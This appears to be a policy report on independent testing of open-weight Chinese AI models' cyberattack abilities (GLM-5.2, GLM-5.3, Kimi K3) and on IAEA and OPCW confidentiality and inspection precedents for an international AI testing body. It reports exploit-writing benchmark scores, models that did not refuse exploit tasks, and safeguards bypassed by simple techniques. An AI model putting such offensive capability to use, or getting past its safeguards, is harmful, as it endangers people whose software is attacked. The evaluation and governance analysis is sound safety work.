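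The GLM-5.2 assessment covered mathematics, science, software, hacking and safeguards. One hacking test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It almost matched both models on competition mathematics. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall abilities and to Opus 4.6 in hacking.

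GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to write exploits in the ten tasks where CAISI checked for refusals. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, although anyone with the weights can make one. CAISI's safeguard results are therefore a lower bound on what a determined user could get from the model.

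Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark that CAISI had written. Keeping the benchmark private stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also means Z.ai can't check the result. A Chinese developer could reasonably object that an American agency with a mandate to promote American AI chose the test and marked it. This objection carries less weight for ExploitBench, which anyone can run.

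UK AISI and CAISI jointly published the next assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, a problem they would not have had with the weights.

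On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

### GLM-5.3 and the repeated test

On 14 August, three weeks after the joint assessment, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's. Japan's AI Safety Institute could check this claim itself because both the weights and the test were public.

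The first test of GLM-5.3 by IPA's AI safety institute went badly wrong. The model scored 0.61 points out of 16 (3.8%), worse than GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The staff read the logs and found that the model had never called the tool that marks its work in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings, mostly to do with how the testing software handled the model's earlier reasoning, the score rose to 8.34 points (52.1%), close to Z.ai's figure. CAISI reported a higher score of about 9.8 points, but counted the best of three attempts at each task.

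A forum that stopped after the first run would have told its members that one of the most capable open-weight models for hacking was nearly harmless. The corrected run would have cost an estimated $679 in usage fees and took about 74 hours of computing time. Many governments could afford that, but fewer have staff who would have doubted the first score.

The institute qualified the corrected score because it had tested the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other defences, and because GLM-5.3 may have been trained on descriptions of the known flaws. Still, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage of attack on eight tasks, compared with one for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2.

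Private testers also found GLM-5.3 capable of cyberattacks. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the firm's best result from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check their figures.

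The size of the gap depends on the test. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index of cyber capability. The gap looks shorter on ExploitBench alone, where GLM-5.3 scored about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier.

| Open-weight model | Measured by | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
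| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

### What open weights do not provide

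Governments get the weights of an open-weight model on the same day as everyone else, including criminals. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 23 days after the weights came out. In early October, when GLM-5.3 had been available to download for more than five weeks, the Japanese institute reported from its tests of GLM-5.2 that advanced exploit-writing had spread only to a limited extent among open models. Its corrected result followed on 30 October.

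Nobody can recall an open-weight model by the time a finding about it arrives. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, add a filter or withdraw the product, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. A forum can still warn people and help them repair their software. The Japanese institute suggests that companies find out which flaws a model has exploited, check whether they use the affected software, and consider this when deciding what to patch first.

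The gap gives defenders some time to prepare, but it mainly helps those who can use the best closed models early. The European Union largely missed this period with Mythos. When the Commission confirmed on 10 September that its cybersecurity agency had received Mythos 5, GLM-5.3 had been publicly available to download for 16 days.

The weights also reveal little about how the developer made the model. A tester can study what happens inside GLM-5.3 as it runs, but cannot recover the full training data, the copies saved during training or the company's records of what went wrong. Published weights also don't show what the developer has built since, so a forum would need Z.ai's permission to learn about its next model.

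### Delayed weights and American chip controls

The leading Chinese developers still publish the weights of their newest models, but some have begun to delay them. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it said it would hold the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published them on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Moonshot similarly planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch.

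Z.ai also said that only verified users in a "trusted access" programme would get the most sensitive hacking functions, according to Baptista and Chen. This restriction would probably stop working once the weights were published. Z.ai can check who uses its own service, but it can't control copies on other people's computers, and the model's refusals are easy to bypass.

These delays between launch and the release of the weights are still useful to a forum, because an outside tester could warn the developer about a problem in time for it to withhold the weights. AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results during that interval. But the developer would have to be willing to listen, and two weeks is a short time to test a model properly.

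The chip controls that Washington issued in November 2026 cover overseas data centres, where Chinese developers can rent computing power they cannot easily buy at home. If the controls work, these developers' next open models may arrive later or be weaker, which would widen the gap. CFR had already suggested in the spring that the gap might be growing, because American companies were using AI to speed up their research. The controls are too recent to have affected any of the measurements above, and they do not restrict weights that are already public.

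A wider gap would give defenders longer to prepare. It would also make open-weight testing less informative about the frontier.

### Who tests models in China

Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, and its partners did much of the model's published testing in China. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security firms, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Working with Zhipu, they used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. This is good evidence that the model can find real flaws, but because Zhipu took part, it was not an independent assessment of the danger.

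Z.ai's published scores also show why a developer's choice of test matters. GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests reasoning about software flaws. But Mythos 5 was far ahead on ExploitBench, which tests writing attacks, with a score of 78.0%.

Unlike the US government, the Chinese government has a role before AI models launch. Since 2023, companies have generally had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. These checks have focused on prohibited content and similar risks, so a model can pass them without anyone measuring how well it can attack a computer network.

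China's nearest equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions presented in Paris in February 2025. This coalition includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Several members do their own technical work on AI safety. The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but it began as a network of existing bodies rather than a single state laboratory like AISI.

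It is unclear whether any foreign evaluator has tested a Chinese model before its launch. The partners named for GLM-5.3 are all Chinese, and the British and American report on Kimi K3 appeared a week after customers could use the model. With open weights, a Chinese laboratory and a British one could at least start by running the same public test on the same model and comparing their methods, without either government or any company having to reveal a secret.

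### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has argued since 2023 that international discussion of AI governance should take place within the United Nations. Its officials say that every country should help make the rules and that poorer countries need help to develop and use the technology. The state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), repeats China's preferred phrase, "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit".

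In July 2025 China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. President Xi Jinping described it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

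WAICO fits poorly with the case for a UN-centred system because it is not part of the UN. The agreement makes it an independent organisation that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That commits WAICO to certain aims but gives the General Assembly no control over WAICO's budget or work. Chinese officials see no conflict, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave them some support. He attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance, and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

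Five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing cited in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). The ministry spoke of China "taking the lead" in ratifying and of working to get the organisation physically running, so WAICO is probably still some way from doing any work of its own.

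China says that all parties are welcome to join WAICO, which would make it a universal body if its admission rules match the invitation. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI and the promotion of safe and ethical systems among WAICO's stated objectives. Chinese officials have not publicly described a laboratory or a procedure for handling confidential findings, or said that Chinese developers would let WAICO test a model early.

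WAICO could nevertheless test Chinese open-weight models as soon as it had staff and computers, and its members might welcome an assessment by someone other than Washington or the developer. They would want to know how free a body based in Shanghai was to publish an unfavourable result about a Chinese company. WAICO would find American closed models much harder to obtain, because of US export law and because its members include Russia and Iran as well as China.

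## How the IAEA protects nuclear information

Russia and Iran's membership would make American developers wary of WAICO, but both countries also belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), along with the United States, China and most other countries. Under a system called safeguards, the agency's inspectors visit nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The inspectors see commercial secrets and sometimes come close to bomb designs. The agency keeps this information from most of its members, but it has had more trouble protecting its own reports, which journalists regularly obtain.

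### The confidentiality rules

A country can join the IAEA if a smaller Board of Governors recommends it and the General Conference, in which every member has a vote, approves. Membership does not entitle a country to see what inspectors learn. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work, or to take instructions from governments.

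Most IAEA inspections follow a 1972 model agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Paragraph 5 bars the agency from publishing what it learns or passing it to any state, with limited exceptions for the Board and for staff who need the information. Paragraph 8 allows the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs.

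Many countries have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors go to more places. Article 15 of its 1997 model text (INFCIRC/540), reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires "a stringent regime" against disclosure, including conditions of employment for staff and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board has to approve this regime and review it periodically. The rules it adopted include an arrangement similar to originator control, in which a state can ask the agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential" and the agency cannot declassify it without that state's consent, according to an Iranian letter in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

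### From the plant to the published report

At a fuel plant, for example, the operator weighs the enriched uranium in a storage area, and the country's nuclear authority reports the amount to the IAEA. An inspector then visits, compares the records with the material in the storage area and measures some of it. INFCIRC/153 requires the state's consent to each inspector's appointment. If a state keeps refusing inspectors, the Board can take up the matter.

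The inspector's results go to the IAEA's secretariat in Vienna. The secretariat calculates the "material unaccounted for", the difference between the recorded amount and the amount found, and tells the inspected state its conclusions.

| Who | What they may see | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and its government | The full record | Their own national rules |
| Inspector | The record and the uranium itself | The state accepts the inspector |
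| Secretariat staff | The record and the inspector's results | Their safeguards duties require it |
| The 35 Board members | Specific information about the country | Only as much as the agency needs to share to do its job |
| Other member states | No right to the record, but notice of any breach | The Board finds that the country has not complied |
| The public | Summarised amounts | The Board decides to publish and the state agrees |

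If a state regards a plant's design information as particularly sensitive, the IAEA must be ready to examine it on the state's premises, so a drawing of the plant may never leave the country. Inspectors can go back and consult the information, but the IAEA holds no copy in Vienna that could leak. American operators can request this treatment from their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which considers the owner's competitive position among other factors.

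The Board includes rival states. Article VI of the Statute reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other members by region. If inspectors find a breach, they tell the director general, who informs the Board. Article XII then requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds to every member and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Members do not need the plant's drawings to understand that a country has broken its obligations.

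### Managed access

Inspectors can answer some questions only by entering a sensitive building. Under managed access, they and the host arrange the visit so that the inspectors can do this without seeing unrelated secrets. The term entered arms control with the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *Managed Access* by Kohen, Rivers and Gilbert. Article 7 of INFCIRC/540 lets a state ask for such arrangements to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. But the arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from obtaining "credible assurance" that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

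Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, describes a plan for plants that would turn plutonium from American and Russian weapons into reactor fuel. The plutonium would arrive in sealed containers because its composition and chemical properties were classified. Inspectors would monitor everything that entered the plant and measure the plutonium as it left, when its properties would no longer be classified. They would not watch the work in between, but once a year they would go inside under managed access to check that no warhead parts had accumulated. They would also look for undeclared openings through which someone could have moved material in or out.

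Annual visits would have been enough only if inspectors could trust their monitoring of each plant's boundary for the rest of the year. The planners therefore thought the two countries would have to build the plants to designs that everyone had agreed on.

### The information barrier

The plan came from the Trilateral Initiative, a joint effort by the United States, Russia and the IAEA from 1996 to 2002. After the Cold War, the two countries had more weapons plutonium than they needed, and they wanted the agency to confirm that the surplus stayed out of weapons. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and the agency's ordinary instruments would have shown its inspectors classified details of the plutonium.

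The technical experts' solution was an information barrier, which gives inspectors a yes-or-no result and hides the underlying data. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. The host puts a closed container into a shielded chamber, where one detector records gamma rays and another counts neutrons. A computer uses the readings to check whether the container holds plutonium, whether the amount exceeds an agreed minimum, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material.

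*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes a machine that shows the inspector a green light for yes or a red light for no. It hides its readings, which would reveal the plutonium's exact mass and composition. It holds classified data only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and it cuts the power if anyone breaks into it.

Inspectors also need a reason to trust that the lights are correct. The designers included an open mode, in which inspectors could run the machine on unclassified plutonium and see all the readings. The instruments work the same way in secure mode, so a correct result in open mode is some evidence that the machine can be trusted with classified material. But two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues report that the team spent a long time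 looking for the causes.

The three parties also found it hard to decide who should supply the machine. Mayhew explains that if the IAEA supplied it, American or Russian officials would want to examine it by methods they would not disclose, and might not return it. If the host supplied it, inspectors would worry that the host had rigged the result. The parties agreed to design, build and test the machine together.

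They never put the system into routine use. In 2002 their working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, and Shea thought the legal arrangements were ready too. But the new Bush and Putin governments were less interested than their predecessors and decided, as Shea later put it, to "call it a success, and walk away". Mayhew agrees that politics was the main cause but also lists unresolved questions, including how to authenticate the equipment and when, if ever, material could leave the scheme. Cost probably mattered less, since one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year, about the same as CAISI's budget. American and Russian laboratories kept developing the machine and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but their governments had still not agreed to use it.

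### Weapon designs in Iraq and Libya

An information barrier works when inspectors do not need to see a weapon's design, but in Iraq and Libya their investigation included the design work. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA the job of uncovering Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former inspector, writes that the agency was used to checking stocks of material and needed significant outside help to investigate weapons.

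The clearest case of access depending on a reader's country came in December 2002, when Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. All 15 members of the Security Council had agreed to wait until UN experts had screened it for information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. PBS (2002) reported that the United States then persuaded the other four permanent members to support its demand to see the document immediately. Dawn reported that the Americans took an unedited version to Washington and made copies for the other four.

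UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* (2002) gives the official explanation that the full text should go to members with the expertise to assess the risks. In practice, these were the five permanent members, which are also the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. They already knew how to build a bomb, so giving them the text was less dangerous.

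The Security Council's ten elected members received an edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration on 17 December 2002. The IAEA had screened the nuclear part and another UN commission had screened the rest, according to UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002). The IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"* says the agency cut details of weapons technology and of attempts to make the material for a bomb, along with anything that could serve as a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment. The agency had received the declaration on 8 December, so editing and distribution took nine days.

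The ambassador of Syria, one of the ten elected members, attended a closed Council meeting but did not take part, explaining that the elected members could not evaluate a document they had not fully received (in UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002)). The complaint was reasonable, because the elected members had to rely on governments that had seen the whole document, and two of those governments invaded Iraq three months later.

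Libya, which gave up its weapons programme in late 2003, had drawings and instructions for a nuclear explosive device, and the agency let even fewer people see these. Member states agreed that two inspectors with security clearances, from two nuclear-weapon states, should study them. The inspectors then used what they learned to look for signs that Libya could build the device. Kelley nevertheless concludes from these cases that IAEA inspectors' security culture needs to improve to the standard of classified work.

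### Intelligence from member states

The IAEA also has to check the intelligence it receives from governments. In Libya it acted on American and British information. In Iraq it compared what governments told it with what its own inspectors found, and in March 2003 it told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

In May 2008 the IAEA reported that it had received much of the material on Iran's suspected weapons work only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. By November 2011 more than ten member states had supplied information. Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries. The restrictions protected the governments' sources but made it harder for Iran to answer the allegations and for other members to judge them.

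Israel later seized part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse. FDD (2019), an American think tank that takes a hard line on Iran, urged the IAEA to demand the documents Israel had left behind. Intelligence like this can help inspectors decide where to look, but it does not give them access. After the war of June 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed nuclear sites, and the agency could not establish the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

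### Spying and leaks

Governments can also use inspections to gather intelligence for themselves. In the 1990s the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), a body separate from the IAEA, dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, and governments lent it many of its experts. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for three years without telling the commission. More generally, according to a paper from the Italian institute IAI, using inspection rights for other purposes can destroy the trust on which arms control depends. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM later in 1999, and the new commission employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them.

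This history matters for AI because a UN testing unit might have to borrow specialists from national security agencies. A developer might reasonably ask whether those specialists were also working for their own governments.

Iran's complaints about the IAEA mainly concern leaks. In its February 2021 letter, Iran said that more than 1,000 people could read confidential reports on GovAtom, the agency's website for governments, including some who had left their countries' missions. It also complained that the press obtained reports before their official release and that former officials disclosed what they knew. Iran wanted the agency to limit the reports to Board members and publish them only with Iran's consent, and it proposed a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's. In October 2021 an Iranian spokesman again cited Article VII in objecting to detailed reports, according to IRNA (2021).

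Confidential information from the agency has leaked. For example, the public learned that the agency could not account for Iran's uranium after the 2025 war because the Associated Press had seen a confidential report. But the agency had circulated that report to member states, any of which could have had its own reasons for showing it to a journalist. Iran's letter does not show that the secretariat was responsible for such leaks.

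Iran's demand for a say over publication has some basis in paragraph 5, which requires the state's agreement even to publish summaries. But a country under investigation could use a veto to hide a breach, and the Statute requires the Board to report breaches to all members.

The IAEA circulated Iran's letter, as Iran had asked, without attaching a reply. In June 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, complained that confidential agency documents had reached the Iranian authorities some years earlier. If so, the agency had failed to protect its files from a country it was inspecting.

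Secrecy also makes the agency harder to examine. McIntosh and Burr complain in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that the agency withholds historical documents held in Vienna even when researchers can read them in American and British archives.

### What an AI testing body could copy

Some of these rules would need little change for AI testing. Testers could examine a model's weights on the developer's own servers, just as nuclear inspectors examine sensitive drawings on the state's premises. A developer could object to a tester with ties to a competitor, and repeated objections could go to a governing board. The IAEA already has to protect the commercial secrets of the plants it inspects, so private ownership is not a decisive obstacle.

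The IAEA's legal position would be much harder to copy. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the NPT have to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, and their governments have to make operators cooperate. Outside the EU, few AI developers have a comparable duty. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are, accept nuclear inspections voluntarily as nuclear-weapon states and choose which facilities are eligible. The US president sent the Additional Protocol to the Senate in 2002 with an arrangement for protecting sensitive information, according to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). A treaty that gave an AI body the right to inspect any American or Chinese model would go well beyond what either country has accepted for its nuclear plants.

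AI evaluators also have a different task from nuclear inspectors, who look for missing quantities of a material whose properties they know. Evaluators often do not know what they will find. Before a test like Zero Energy, nobody could write a yes-or-no question about each method a model might invent.

An information barrier could still help once evaluators know what to test for. A sealed computer could give a model a secret set of hacking tasks and report only whether its score passed an agreed threshold. This would hide the weights from the testers and the tasks from the developer. A body with many members could use such a computer to confirm a danger that a national institute had already found.

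But the sealed test could easily give false reassurance. Japan's institute caught the fault in its first GLM-5.3 test only by reading the logs. An information barrier would have hidden those logs and shown the model as below the threshold. Testers could copy the Trilateral Initiative's open mode by first running the sealed system on an open-weight model whose score they knew. This would catch some errors but might miss a fault in how the software handled a particular model.

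In ordinary nuclear inspections, the IAEA can report that uranium is missing without revealing how the plant works. With an AI model, however, a working exploit may be both the best evidence of the danger and the information that most needs protecting. The inspection in Libya is therefore a better precedent than routine safeguards. A forum could let two or three cleared specialists examine the exploit on the developer's premises, then tell the members only what the model can do and how serious the danger is. The developer and its government would have to accept those specialists, and the other members would have to trust their judgement.

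## How the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban bodies share information

In April 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gave its member states, including Russia, a confidential report identifying the nerve agent used in an attack in England that Britain blamed on Russia. The IAEA had been far more cautious with Libya's bomb design, which only two inspectors studied. A bomb design shows how to build a weapon, whereas the OPCW's report gave the chemical's name and structure, and nothing public suggests that it explained how to make the chemical.

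The OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, had 193 members in 2018 (The Moscow Times, 2018). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is nearly as large and shares its evidence more freely. It sends measurements from its monitoring stations to every government that has signed its treaty, often before analysts have interpreted them.

### The OPCW's confidentiality rules

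Some ordinary industrial chemicals can also go into weapons, so OPCW inspectors visit commercial plants and see trade secrets there. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) sets out the Convention's rules for protecting them. A state can designate information it provides as confidential. The director-general can do the same if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the Convention. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need and may not record anything they come across by chance that is unrelated to compliance. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there.

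In its policy on confidentiality, the OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three grades.

| Grade | Effect of an unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm to the treaty, a state or a company | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, lists of a plant's customers |

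A document's grade determines how carefully people must handle it, and a separate need-to-know test determines who may read it. Nobody in the secretariat gets access through rank alone, and staff need written permission, case by case, to see Highly Protected information. However, every member state has an automatic right to the data it needs to check other members' compliance, such as annual declarations, whatever the data's grade. A state can insist on strict handling, but it may not use confidentiality to hide a violation.

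An AI forum could copy this separation. It could send a model's score on a hacking test to all its members under strict handling rules, but let only a few of its own staff read the logs.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, and the Annex forbids them to disclose confidential information even after that. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before letting an employee see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. If an employee leaks information, the director-general can discipline them and, in a serious case, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. Former employees who leak can lose financial benefits.

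These rules do less for a company whose secrets have already leaked. Under the Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. A Confidentiality Commission considers disputes between a member state and the organisation. Governments nominate its 20 members, four from each of five regions, but the members serve in a personal capacity. The Commission tries mediation first, and its recommendations are not binding, although two states in dispute can agree to accept a binding ruling. Companies cannot bring a case themselves under the policy, so a company would have to persuade its government to act. Iran wanted the IAEA to set up a similar commission, but an AI developer whose model weights had leaked would probably want something stronger.

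### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer also fell ill. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a class of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. On 14 March Britain concluded that the Russian state was highly likely to be responsible (Bristow (2018), in *British Ambassador to Russia briefing on the Salisbury attack*).

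Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently, in documents dated 14 and 21 March. An advance team arrived on 19 March, and the full team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the experts checked the three patients' identities against official photographs, took their blood, and collected samples at places that might still be contaminated. They also obtained portions of the samples that British officials had taken, to check the British analysis.

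The sealed samples reached the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands on 23 March. Staff divided each one in front of a British expert and gave Britain a portion. They then sent the environmental samples to two designated laboratories and the blood samples to two others. Designated laboratories are outside laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW. They keep their status by taking regular proficiency tests, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and they must sign secrecy agreements.

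On 4 April the director-general told the Executive Council, the elected group of states that oversees the OPCW's work, that Britain would receive the report on the results and that other members could see it only if Britain agreed (OPCW, *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting*, 2018). Britain had already said that it would prefer to share it. The director-general also said that the OPCW does not tell members which laboratories it has chosen. That makes it harder for a government to pressure the laboratories.

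Britain received the report on 11 April. All four laboratories had found the nerve agent, confirming Britain's identification. The next day the OPCW published a two-page summary, which described the chemical as highly pure but left its name and structure to the "full classified report" available to member states. Wilson (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson*, told the Council on 18 April that Britain had asked for every member to receive the unredacted report, and that delegations had received the same document as Britain.

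| Recipient | What it received | What it did not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The full report and a portion of each sample | The names of the laboratories, on the OPCW's stated practice |
| Each pair of laboratories | Either the environmental or the blood samples | The other type of sample |
| Other member states, including Russia | The full report, with Britain's consent | The names of the laboratories and of the OPCW's experts |
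| The public | The summary | The chemical's name and structure |

The OPCW finished its report 28 days after Britain's first request and 19 days after the samples arrived in the Netherlands. After another poisoning in nearby Amesbury that summer, the OPCW sent samples to two laboratories, which found the same chemical as in Salisbury. Britain again asked the OPCW to give the report to all members and publish a summary.

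Salisbury is a favourable case for sharing information because Britain, whose consent the OPCW needed, was the victim and wanted everyone to see the evidence. If Britain had refused, only it and the OPCW would have had the report. If a forum found that an AI model was dangerous, it would usually need consent from the government of the country whose company built the model. That government might prefer to tell a few allies, or nobody.

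### Russia's objections and the attempted break-in

Russia received the report but was not persuaded. Wilson told the Council that the Russian embassy in London had said in advance that Russia would accept the results only if its own experts took part. Russia then suggested that the agent was too unstable for the findings to be right. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said that a leading laboratory had identified a different substance, BZ, which incapacitates people but is not a nerve agent. Wilson replied that none of the four laboratories had detected BZ in the samples from Salisbury. The director-general explained to the Council that the OPCW's laboratory had prepared a control sample containing a chemical related to BZ as a routine check on the other laboratories' work.

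If Lavrov had seen a genuine laboratory result, someone had leaked it. The detail was accurate enough to sound alarming, but it was misleading because it was incomplete. An AI forum could have the same problem if a test log, such as the one from the Japanese institute's first, faulty run of GLM-5.3, leaked without the notes explaining it.

The report could not establish who was responsible. Wilson acknowledged that neither the OPCW nor the British laboratory had identified the country or laboratory that made the poison. Britain's accusation also rested on intelligence about Russia's weapons programme and its motives. The OPCW's members were divided on whether it should assign blame. In June 2018 they voted by a majority of more than two-thirds to set up a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in November they voted 82 to 30 to reject a Russian-backed attempt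 to limit the new powers.

Russia also appears to have tried to hack the OPCW's systems. The UK government told the Executive Council that the Russian military had carried out a cyber operation against the OPCW's offices around the time the organisation was analysing the Salisbury samples. Dutch authorities stopped the operation on 13 April, the day after the summary came out. They expelled four Russian officers who had parked beside the headquarters in a car full of equipment for attacking Wi-Fi networks. Russia denied the accusation.

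Russia, as an OPCW member, could already obtain the full Salisbury report, so its officers may have been looking for information that members do not get, such as the names of the laboratories, internal messages or material from the OPCW's new investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria. Restricting the report to Britain's allies would not have protected any of this, since it was in the secretariat's own systems. A body that tested frontier models would be at least as attractive a target. It would have to protect its most sensitive information, the credentials for using the models and the full test logs, from both members and outsiders.

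### Challenge inspections

The OPCW worked in Salisbury because Britain invited it, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also allows inspections without an invitation. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse and gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

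The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It must decide within 12 hours of receiving the request, by a three-quarter majority of all its members. The Council has 41 members, according to FDD (2024), so blocking takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the Council misses the deadline or falls short of that majority, the inspection goes ahead. Most international bodies, by contrast, act only once enough governments agree.

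The inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty through the kind of managed access that the IAEA later adopted. If it does not give the inspectors full access, it must offer them another way to establish the facts. The final report goes to every member, along with the inspectors' assessment of how far the state cooperated.

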